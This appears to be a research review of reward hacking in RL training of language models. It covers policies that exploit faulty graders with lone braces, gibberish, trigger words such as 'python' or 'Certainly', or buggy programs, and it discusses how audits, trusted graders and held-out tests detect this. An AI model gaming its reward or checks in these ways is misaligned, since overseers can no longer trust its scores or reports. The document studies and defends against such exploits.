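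Ray also ran some of the responses through existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic responses. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't given as the final answer, so whether these are false acceptances depends on what the task requires. A standard validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but it couldn't parse any of them. An audit should therefore count failures to reach a verdict separately from rejections, as Xin's did for the 12.7% of equivalent answers that the cascade couldn't process.

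The last part of the study tested the effect of optimising against a buggy grader, without using a language model. A search program drew responses from a pool of templates, kept those that earned the most reward, altered them and repeated the process. With the buggy arithmetic grader, the average reward reached 0.967, but the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of the final responses. When the strict grader supplied the reward, the average reward and the share of correct responses were both 0.762. A simple reinforcement learner with one adjustable weight per template gave similar results, with a reward of 0.972 and correctness of 0.169. Someone who compared the runs by reward alone would have preferred the buggy grader each time.

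This shows that optimisation can settle on an exploit when one is easy to find, as it was here. Random querying found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. If the attempts were independent, about three-quarters of the templates must have been exploits. A language model chooses from far more possible responses, and the grader will reject most of its wrong answers. The published figures also cover only the final round, so they don't show how much of the gap existed before the search began.

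### Whether a policy will find the weakness

An audit can prove that a grader accepts a certain wrong answer, but it is much harder to predict whether a policy will come to rely on that answer. For example, Huang and colleagues tested two small judges, and the version without fine-tuning accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. In training, however, the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge, partly with gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the other judge. This isn't fully convincing, since both runs started from the same model and it produced gibberish in one of them.

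Audits can also miss weaknesses, depending on how hard the auditor looks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for troublesome words among the judges' own likely outputs instead of using a fixed list. These words pushed false acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though more realistic attacks were less effective. They also cite an audit of software tests. A single attempt found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 18.4% of tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%.

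A grader's error rates may also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published rates come from a fixed set of answers. They cite one grader without reference answers whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it graded became stronger. That happened outside reinforcement learning, and they regard a similar change in graders with reference answers as a hypothesis.

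The most relevant answers to audit are the policy's own. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang's audit, which used 16 samples per task, predicted where weak code tests would reward wrong programs. But a wrong answer that a policy gives 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of appearing in 16 samples, and training may draw many more attempts at the same problem.

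## What happens when models train against graders that err

An audit can list the wrong answers that a grader accepts, but only a training run can show whether a policy will come to rely on them. Three experiments tracked such runs with a second, more trusted grader, and their results seem to conflict. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an exact arithmetic grader. Depending on the error, their policies either stopped improving early or lost the ability to do sums. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that seemed sound for about 450 iterations, until the policy began to submit gibberish. Zhang used weak code tests that accepted bad programs throughout training, and found almost no effect on the policy's ability.

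### Near misses: a rise and then a stall

Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They chose the difficulty so that both models solved about 20% of the sums at the start and about 90% after 500 steps of training with an exact grader. Each step used 64 new sums, with four attempts at each.

The grader that accepts any answer within 10% of the true value does little harm at first. A policy usually has to do most of the sum correctly to get that close, so rewarding near misses still teaches arithmetic, and true accuracy rises. The tolerance becomes a problem once the policy gets that close nearly every time. By about step 50, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer. All the attempts at a sum then tend to earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy from 80.637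 to the correct 79.637.

By then the training reward was close to its maximum. True accuracy had stalled well below it, as a final test on 500 new sums with the exact grader confirmed:

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
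| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grading errors left the two models 3 and 6 points worse than the exact grader did, while accepting near misses left them 16 and 39 points worse. Widening the tolerance from 10% to 100% lowered the results by only two to four more points. Systematic false rejections mostly just delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid them. For example, when the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

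The Qwen column somewhat overstates the benefit of training. The untrained model solves 20.6% of the sums when it samples words as randomly as in training, but 53.3% at a less random setting. Much of its improvement may therefore come from answering more consistently, which any reward for roughly correct answers would encourage. Given 16 attempts per sum, the untrained model already solved 86.2% at least once, and near-miss training raised that only to 87.4%.

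Training against a grader with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, allowing only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The grader then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet true accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. Unlike a two-sided tolerance, a one-sided tolerance rewards a policy for missing in one particular direction.

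The effect also depends on the starting model. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, near-miss training reduced true accuracy at every tolerance they tried except one part in ten thousand. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers did little to make it more accurate.

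### "Certainly" and "python"

The other two graders in the table accept any answer that contains a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answer with it and then did the sum much as before. When the word was "python", the policy started writing code and making up the output, which was about −33.05 for the sum that equals 79.637.

Once an answer contains the trigger, the sum no longer affects the reward in either case. What differs is the behavior that comes with the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take the attempts that contain the trigger t, compute the advantage each would have had under the exact grader, and average:

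C(t) = mean of A*ᵢ over the attempts that contain t

Here A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt i when all the rewards come from the exact grader. With one correct attempt in four, the advantages are again +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears in the correct attempt and one wrong attempt, its average advantage in that group is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong attempts, the average is −0.58.

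To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases occurred in between 5% and 15% of the model's answers before training. Four examples:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
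| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that is associated with correct answers can spread even if it starts out fairly rare, because ordinary learning favors it too. The policy then writes the phrase everywhere, gets full reward, and stops improving. A phrase associated with wrong answers may spread or fade. "Let me verify" was uncommon enough to fade as the policy improved, and the run ended nearly as well as one with an exact grader. "Reason step by" was about twice as common and spread until the policy repeated its instructions over and over and never gave an answer. The two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, so their starting frequency probably decided the outcome. However, each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the 51 runs hit a time limit early, so the boundary between phrases that spread and phrases that fade is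 known only roughly.

The trigger also has to yield more reward than solving the problem. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy adopted the trigger. A likely reason is that a policy that solves nine sums in ten gets an average reward of 0.9, which is more than the trigger would yield.

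Using the exact grader on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies mostly kept the trigger and learned to solve the sum as well. The pattern of plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Competition with the task also seems to affect when an exploit appears. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score open-ended answers against written criteria. They added a bonus for one chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight combinations of feature and dataset. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they compared how often the feature appeared in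 successful and unsuccessful answers:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds in successful answers, relative to unsuccessful ones | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical answers | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical answers | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
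| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

In the other two combinations, the policy never exploited the bonus, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to find. Six onsets is a small sample, but their order is striking, and the late exploits were also the most harmful. On the medical benchmark, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8, while the models trained with the other two exploited bonuses scored slightly above the untrained model. An exploit that interferes with the task may therefore appear later and do more harm.

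### A judge that failed after 450 iterations

Planted triggers are easy to find, but in Huang and colleagues' runs the policy had to find a flaw that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems per batch. A rule grader marked every answer first, and in most runs a judge then rechecked the answers the rule had rejected. Recovering correct answers that the rule had wrongly rejected improved accuracy. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone.

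Huang and colleagues hoped that a version of this judge they had fine-tuned for grading would work better, since it had done better on real answers before training. For about 450 iterations, the training reward from this judge stayed close to the reference reward from GPT-4o. Then the training reward surged, and the reference reward later fell steeply. The policy had switched to answering with lone braces and gibberish, and its benchmark accuracy fell too.

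The headline result shows neither the exploit nor the collapse. The best checkpoint of that run averaged 55.6%, compared with 41.0% for the untrained model and 55.0% for training with the rule grader. Huang and colleagues scored the benchmarks without the exploited judge, using a script built on the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, which compares answers by rule and would have given a lone brace no credit. They also reported the best checkpoint of each run, which in this case probably came before the collapse. The gain of 14.6 points is therefore probably mostly genuine.

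On two other training sets the damage reached the best checkpoint as well:

| Grader used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The first two columns give averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With the fine-tuned judge, reward diverged from the reference at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. On WebInstruct-Verified, the trained model ended up slightly worse than the untrained one. General-Verifier gave better results on all three sets, although it had accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned judge in static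 tests.

Another run on DeepScaleR used xVerify-3B, one of the discriminative judges, and the policy didn't exploit it. Between steps 50 and 550, the training reward rose 12.3 points, from 43.3% to 55.6%, and the GPT-4o reference rose 12.1 points, from 43.2% to 55.3%. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% to 21.7% over the same period.

### Which flaw a policy finds

Why the policy left the ordinary judge alone is more of a puzzle, since gibberish fooled that judge more often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation that combines how often the policy writes an exploit with how often the judge accepts it:

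exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits in one training step. It depends on the exact text the policy tends to write, so an average over many kinds of non-answer can mislead. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the ordinary judge.

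The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of 14 known kinds of exploit in only 19 of 174,760 responses. When Lyu and colleagues trained it directly against the fine-tuned judge, it never began to exploit the judge. So they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits, before running reinforcement learning. On hard problems, with the same starting policies for both judges, training led to exploitation of the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and of the ordinary judge in one.

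Exploitation took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploits took hold after between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, so those with more exposure appeared sooner. They also wrote down predictions for six runs in which the policy had learned just two exploits, and all six were correct. In one pair, the judge accepted "Thought process:" more readily than a lone brace, but the policy wrote the brace several times as often, and the brace took hold first.

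All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the starting policy solved only once or twice in eight tries. There was none on problems it solved five to seven times, even with high exposure. This is consistent with GRPO giving the largest advantage to a lone accepted attempt.

Exposure predicts which exploit comes first, but the policy may not stay with it. Of the runs with two exploits, four began with the one the policy wrote more often, and in three of those the policy had switched by step 300 to the one the judge accepted more often. Once nearly every attempt in a group uses the first exploit, it has little advantage, and a more reliable one can displace it.

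A grader's error doesn't affect a policy that can't produce the trigger, at least for a while. Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the grader that ruined the other two policies had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of eight models that could overwrite the program that tested them, in which only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Models can also learn the exploit before reinforcement learning. When researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two of them began using it within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed.

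Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 runs on MATH against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly because the policy began outputting empty answers. Huang and colleagues' trouble-free run with the ordinary judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe.

### Weak tests and 8.37 points of extra reward

Zhang's experiment concerns bugs specific to individual exercises, unlike the lone brace, which can earn reward on almost any problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on the same 250 MBPP exercises in two groups of five runs. In one group, a program earned reward if it passed the exercise's original tests. In the other, it had to pass the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+ instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the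 data.

The weak tests rewarded 58.8% of attempts and the stronger tests 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 percentage points. Of the attempts that the weak tests rewarded, about 15% failed the stronger tests.

Most of these false acceptances came from exercises that Zhang had identified in advance. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and checked for any that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit flagged 77 exercises as exposed. During training with the weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded answers on those exercises were false acceptances, assuming the stronger tests are correct, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The share of false acceptances in the audit also predicted how exercises ranked during training, with a correlation of 0.80, and controlling for difficulty barely changed that correlation. Repairing the tests of the 18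 worst exercises would have removed about half of the false acceptances. The audit's clean results were less reliable, since training produced false acceptances on 74 exercises where the 16 samples had shown none.

The choice of tests made little difference to the policy's ability. After 400 steps, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 held-out problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The stronger tests scored both sets of models, so false acceptances by the weak tests could not hide a difference. The whole interval is below 1.5 points, the largest loss Zhang had decided in advance to accept.

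That margin is generous given how little the training improved these models. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP exercises and by less than two on HumanEval+, a second set of programming problems. A loss of 0.74 points, the top of the interval, would be a sizeable part of such a gain. Weaker tests may also have done some harm where one would expect it, on the 47 held-out exercises with known gaps in their tests. The models trained with stronger tests scored 1.60 points higher on those exercises. But five exercises accounted for 60% of that difference, and the difference reversed sign when Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model.

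### How much of the extra reward went to wrong code

So far, a false acceptance has meant only that a program passed the weak tests and failed the stronger ones. Zhang wanted to know how many of these programs were really wrong, but this was hard to determine. In a first check of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In a second check, 6 of 20 verdicts were reversed on closer evidence. Zhang then stopped sampling, wrote explicit rules for excusing a program, and applied them to all 2,821 cases.

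The first version of the rules left 68.84% of the cases classified as wrong code. As Zhang found more faults in the stronger tests, that share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a buggy reference solution, so 48 of the 102 tests have the wrong expected answer, such as 0 for "Aaa". Another exercise is about whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals, which crash correct programs. Other programs were correct but too slow for the very large inputs in the extra tests.

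The 95% interval for the final figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster on certain exercises. The same analysis gave 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for a Llama model, whose programs had received the least checking. Zhang trusts the final figure most, because a new rule could only lower the share and so weaken the case that the weak tests reward real bugs. That's reasonable, but each of the two revisions lowered the figure by about ten points, so a third would probably lower it too.

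The adjudication also changes how to interpret the 8.37-point difference in reward. Programs that passed only the weak tests made up 8.8% of all attempts. If 47.57% of them were wrong, the weak tests rewarded wrong code in about 4.2% of attempts. Much of the remaining difference comes from stronger tests that rejected correct or at least defensible programs.

### Old mistakes or new ones

A policy could learn to write more of the buggy programs because they are rewarded, which Zhang calls learned exploitation. It could also earn these rewards by continuing to make its usual mistakes, which the weak tests don't penalize. Zhang calls this selection, and the evidence from these runs favors it.

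If models were learning to exploit the grader, false acceptances should make up a growing share of rewarded answers. In Zhang's runs, that share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang's samples from the untrained models also suggest that the mistakes predate training. On nine of the 11 exercises with persistent false acceptances, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among those of the trained models. Other ways of counting give seven or ten exercises.

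The policy also did not settle on a single way to fool the grader. On the exercise with the largest persistent group of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for cheats that appeared deliberate, such as hard-coded test answers, found none. Zhang also checked whether training had made the models more likely to produce falsely accepted programs relative to correct ones, by an amount too small to show up in samples, and detected no such change after controlling for program length.

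Because 400 steps may be too few to show an increase, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800. The share of groups in which every accepted program was wrongly accepted didn't grow for either model. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to detect a rise of about half a percentage point per 100 steps, or about four points over the whole run. The Llama runs would have missed a rise of that size more often than not.

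The reward sometimes favored wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false acceptance, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to code that failed the stronger tests. If GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, those mistakes should have become more common, so it is still a little odd that they did not.

### Counting attempts instead of steps

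One likely reason that they didn't is that each mistake had very few chances to earn reward. The totals that Zhang published imply about 6,400 attempts per 400-step run. Spread over 250 exercises, that is roughly 26 attempts per exercise, or about three groups of eight. The other experiments were much larger:

| Experiment | Attempts per step | Steps | Attempts | What the exploit works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
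| Zhang | 16 | 400 | 6,400 | One exercise |
| Lyu and colleagues | 256 | 300 | 76,800 | Most problems |
| Egashira and colleagues | 256 | 500 | 128,000 | Every problem |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,192 | 450, when exploitation began | About 3.7 million | Many problems |

The figure for Huang and colleagues assumes that each iteration drew a new batch.

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit took hold only after it had earned at least 234 rewards. Those exploits worked across problems and the models were different, so the number isn't a threshold for Zhang's runs. But a bug that earns rewards on only one exercise could earn at most about 26 in a 400-step run, or about 51 in an 800-step one, so it would have been surprising if it had taken hold. The experiment therefore can't establish Gupta and Joshi's view that a policy cannot exploit such bugs. The policy could already write the buggy programs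 and the tests accepted them, but this didn't happen often enough. A longer run on the same exercises might provide the missing repetition.

Batch size also affects which exploits a policy finds. Lyu and colleagues' untrained policy produced an exploit about once in 9,200 responses. That is about one every 36 steps at 256 attempts per step, but it would be nearly one per iteration with Huang and colleagues' batches. Huang and colleagues' policy was a different model and may have had different tendencies, but the larger batches could explain why it found a flaw without any preparation.

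The absence of visible exploits over a few hundred steps is weak evidence about the next few hundred. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge would have passed inspection at iteration 400 on DeepScaleR. A 400-step limit would have missed both self-praise exploits in Wang and colleagues' study, the most damaging ones. A plateau in true accuracy may not last either. In one of Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs, which used the Dr. GRPO variant, true accuracy was stable until about step 200 and then slowly declined as the policy gave more answers that were close but wrong.

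The effect of model size is also unknown. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer programs. A more capable policy would solve more of the exercises and so make fewer of the mistakes that small models make, but it could also produce triggers that a small model never writes.

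## Held-out tests scored by the training grader

Testing a policy on new problems shows whether what it learned in training carries over, but exploits can carry over too. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a language model applies a table of replacement rules to an input, and an answer is correct only if every replacement is right. The training grader checks only the last pair in the answer, so a policy could earn full reward by working out that pair and guessing the rest.

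Moya and colleagues used 608 tasks for training, 208 for calibration and 208 for testing, with no combination of rule table and input shared between groups. A policy that gets only the last pair right would still pass the test tasks. The experimenters can distinguish it from a competent policy only because they have separate labels that cover every replacement.

An exploit inflates a held-out score only to the extent that the new problems share the weakness it uses. Testing on new problems therefore filters out many exercise-specific bugs like those Zhang studied, but gives almost no protection against exploits such as a lone brace that fools a judge or the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' runs.

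### Four combinations of problems and graders

A researcher can test a policy on training problems or on new ones, and can score the answers with the training grader or a different one. Each combination can detect different faults:

| | Training grader | Different grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Training problems** | Shows whether the reward is rising, but can't separate solving from memorising or exploiting | Shows whether rewarded answers are correct, but can't separate solving from memorising |
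| **New problems** | Exposes memorised answers and exploits that work only on particular training problems | Also exposes exploits that carry over, unless the second grader accepts them too |

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) runs a second grader during training. Its tasks come from executable software policies, so a program can compute the correct verdict exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model trains against a deliberately degraded grader while the exact grader also scores every attempt, which shows the gap between reward and correctness at each step. This detects an exploit as it develops, but doesn't show whether the model would use it elsewhere.

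*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The validation score is the average reward the training grader gives on held-out problems, including partial credit for programs that build but don't verify. Late in training, the model kept improving on the training problems while its results on the held-out ones diverged. This comparison revealed overfitting, but it couldn't have revealed a policy that learned to collect partial credit equally well on both sets. The paper separately examines whether higher reward came from programs that verified.

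Comparing the training grader's scores with a more trusted grader's, on both training problems and new ones, can show how widely an exploit works. Suppose the two graders agreed before training, but afterwards the training grader accepts 90% of a policy's answers to training problems and the trusted grader accepts 70%. If they accept 80% and 60% on new problems, the 20-point gap has carried over and the exploit works on problems in general. If they accept 62% and 60%, the exploit works mostly on particular training problems. Someone who saw only the training grader's scores on new problems would prefer the policy with 80% to the one with 62%, although the trusted grader accepts 60% of the answers from each.

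### Leaked test problems

New problems address a different fault, in which the model's training data already contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them continue it. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

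Leakage also helps explain why rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, or for certain wrong answers, raised its accuracy on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that could not have been in the model's earlier training data. When they trained the model on these problems, only accurate rewards produced a steady improvement. They attribute the earlier gains to the model recalling leaked answers.

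A different grader wouldn't have revealed the leak, because a recalled answer is correct and any sound grader accepts it. Fresh problems scored by the same grader wouldn't reveal an exploit that works on any problem, so a project that has checked carefully for contamination may still have an inflated score.

### Which projects share a grader

Xin notes that the programs that supply rewards in RLVR also produce the accuracy figures that papers report on benchmarks such as MATH. Some projects reuse their own training grader more directly than others. Examples are easy to find, but the projects below aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of the field does this.

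PSRL's *RLVR*, the guide to an open training framework, describes software that makes it easy to share a grader between training and validation. Each task supplies one function that returns both a "score" and an "acc" (accuracy) for an answer, and the framework logs validation accuracy under "acc". A project could calculate the two values differently within that function. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model as the grader both for training on its own problem collection and for evaluation on its own benchmark. The Dafny project has the most complete overlap, since its validation score is the training reward computed on other problems.

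Other projects separate the training grader from the evaluation grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains with one judge and scores held-out responses with a stronger "golden" one, but cautions that agreement with the golden judge doesn't establish that a verdict is correct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues score the same evaluation set with both the training judge and a reference panel. Zhang scored all the trained models with the stronger tests, regardless of which tests had supplied the reward.

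*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses the same proof checker for training and evaluation but scores them differently. The training reward gives partial credit for each part of a proof that goes through, while the reported figure counts only programs that verify completely. On one repair task, that figure rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. A policy can't raise it by collecting partial credit, but a flaw in the proof checker could still affect both the reward and the reported figure.

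### Two cases in which new problems gave no warning

Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming exercises and tested it on different ones. The same code ran the tests in both stages, and an audit after the first analysis found four defects in the scoring:

- For HumanEval, the program defined the function containing the tests but never called it.
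- For APPS, one of the training sets, it stored the tests as text and never ran them.
- Several analysis scripts counted a program as a full pass if it earned more than half of the available credit.
- A submitted program could return an object that claims to be equal to any expected answer.

The defects could only raise scores, by passing programs that should have failed. The APPS tests were used for training rewards and the HumanEval tests for part of the held-out score, so during both training and evaluation a program could pass without being tested. Fetanat dropped the three models trained with this grader and withheld the test-based scores of all the trained models. The published account therefore doesn't show how much the defects inflated the gains, or whether the policy learned to exploit them.

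Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found a milder version of the problem in mathematics. They used the same default grader to compute both the reward and the main held-out accuracy. It reads the number in the box, or the last number in the response if there is no box. Since an answer without a box could earn full reward, some policies gradually stopped using boxes.

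The training grader gave one of these runs 40% on 1,543 MATH problems that no earlier study in the project had used for evaluation. Runs of its kind averaged 41.5%, so the result looked normal. A strict grader, which accepts only boxed answers, gave the same run 19%. Some or all of the 21-point difference may be correct answers written outside a box. But this run shows that a large change in behaviour can leave the training grader's score on unseen problems almost unchanged.

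The change could also have distorted a comparison between training methods. Singh and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that chooses problems of intermediate difficulty. In two of the 24 pairs of runs in one study, only the ordinary GRPO policy had stopped using boxes. In those pairs, the version that chooses problems led by 24.7 and 22.3 points under the strict grader, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 under the default grader. When Singh and colleagues retrained the affected configurations with the strict grader as the reward, they found no such drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy.

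### One model, three ways to read an answer

An informal experiment published online in 2026 compared three rules for extracting answers from the same outputs. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 100 school-level math word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for the final answer between a pair of tags. A lenient rule could accept the right number even if it appeared only in the working, a second rule took the last number in the response, and a strict rule read only the text between the tags.

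To audit the rules, the experimenter generated 500 responses and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in each. On a separate set of 50, the model's readings matched the experimenter's in 48, and the experimenter traced both disagreements to human mistakes.

| Rule | Precision (accepted answers that were correct) | Recall (correct answers that it accepted) | False acceptances in 500 answers |
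|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70.3% | 96.4% | 57 |
| Last number | 96.2% | 91.4% | 5 |
| Strict tags | 95.7% | 31.4% | 2 |

When the lenient rule supplied the reward, the held-out score under the same rule rose 12.1 points, from 37.7% to 49.8%. Under the more precise last-number rule, the score rose 7.7 points, from 25.8% to 33.5%.

The error rates in the audit suggest that this difference isn't just due to one rule being consistently more lenient. If those rates had stayed fixed, the measured gains would imply true gains of about 15 points by the lenient rule and about 9 by the last-number rule. These can't both be right, so either the error rates changed during training or the difference is partly noise. The answer format certainly changed. The share of answers with the requested tags fell from 39% to 6%, because the lenient rule didn't require them.

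The experimenter also had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark a final test, and it found 46% correct both before and after training. This doesn't show that the whole gain was false, because the model chose its words partly at random during training but always chose the most probable next word in the final test. Under the last-number rule, the untrained model scored 26.5% with random choice and about 44% without it, a difference larger than any of the gains. The final test also had only 50 problems, so the standard error of a 46% score was about seven points. Each reward had only one training run.

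The model trained with the last-number rule scored 32% on the same final test, well below the untrained model, although that rule made by far the fewest errors in the audit. Grading errors can't easily explain the low score, which more likely comes from the variation in small runs and small tests or from the switch in decoding method.

A shared grader can also mislead by counting better formatting as better accuracy. In the run rewarded by the strict rule, the strict score rose from 10% to 27%, while the last-number score rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The share of answers with tags rose from 42% to 89%. Most of the 17-point gain therefore came from correct answers that the grader had previously rejected for their format.

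### Partly independent graders

A second grader helps only if it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. Let c be the share of the training grader's false acceptances that the second grader also accepts. Earlier, a hypothetical policy gained 14 points in measured accuracy, of which six were real and eight were false. A second grader that makes no other mistakes would measure a gain of

6 + 8c points

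The second grader measures the true gain if c is 0 and reproduces the inflated gain if c is 1, even if it is a different program. At c = 0.5, it measures a gain of 10 points, which shows a problem but is still four points too high.

Different graders can have the same errors because they share code. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, part of an open training framework, has a note saying it was adapted from verl, another such framework. The shared code includes the function that finds the last boxed expression in a response. If a researcher trains with one of these graders and tests with the other, any mistake in the shared code will affect both scores.

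Language models from one family may also share weaknesses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using Doubao-mini as the judge. Doubao-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the sum of the points. The paper doesn't use Doubao-mini for evaluation. Its main evaluation judge is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it uses Doubao-lite, from the same family as Doubao-mini, for comparison.

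Both evaluation judges scored answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, in two ways. The first score, "coverage", uses criteria written for each question, the kind of checklist that training had rewarded. The second uses criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Judge | Relation to the training judge | Coverage, before → after training | Physician criteria, before → after training |
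|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | Same family | 38.1 → 55.8 (+17.7) | 78.0 → 69.8 (−8.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Different family | 26.6 → 32.1 (+5.5) | 54.1 → 26.0 (−28.1) |

The related judge measured more than three times the gain and less than a third of the loss. A judge that was more lenient by a constant amount wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would shrink both changes or leave both alone. The share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed also rose, from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after it in each of three training runs. The trained model's answers were about four times as long, and in several other comparisons Doubao-lite favoured longer answers more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A shared preference for length could therefore explain part of the difference.

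Doubao-lite, a partly independent judge, correctly detected that the model had become worse on the physician criteria but got the size of the decline wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also imperfect. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, recorded a fall from 33.7 to 14.4 on the same criteria, so the large loss is unlikely to be specific to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

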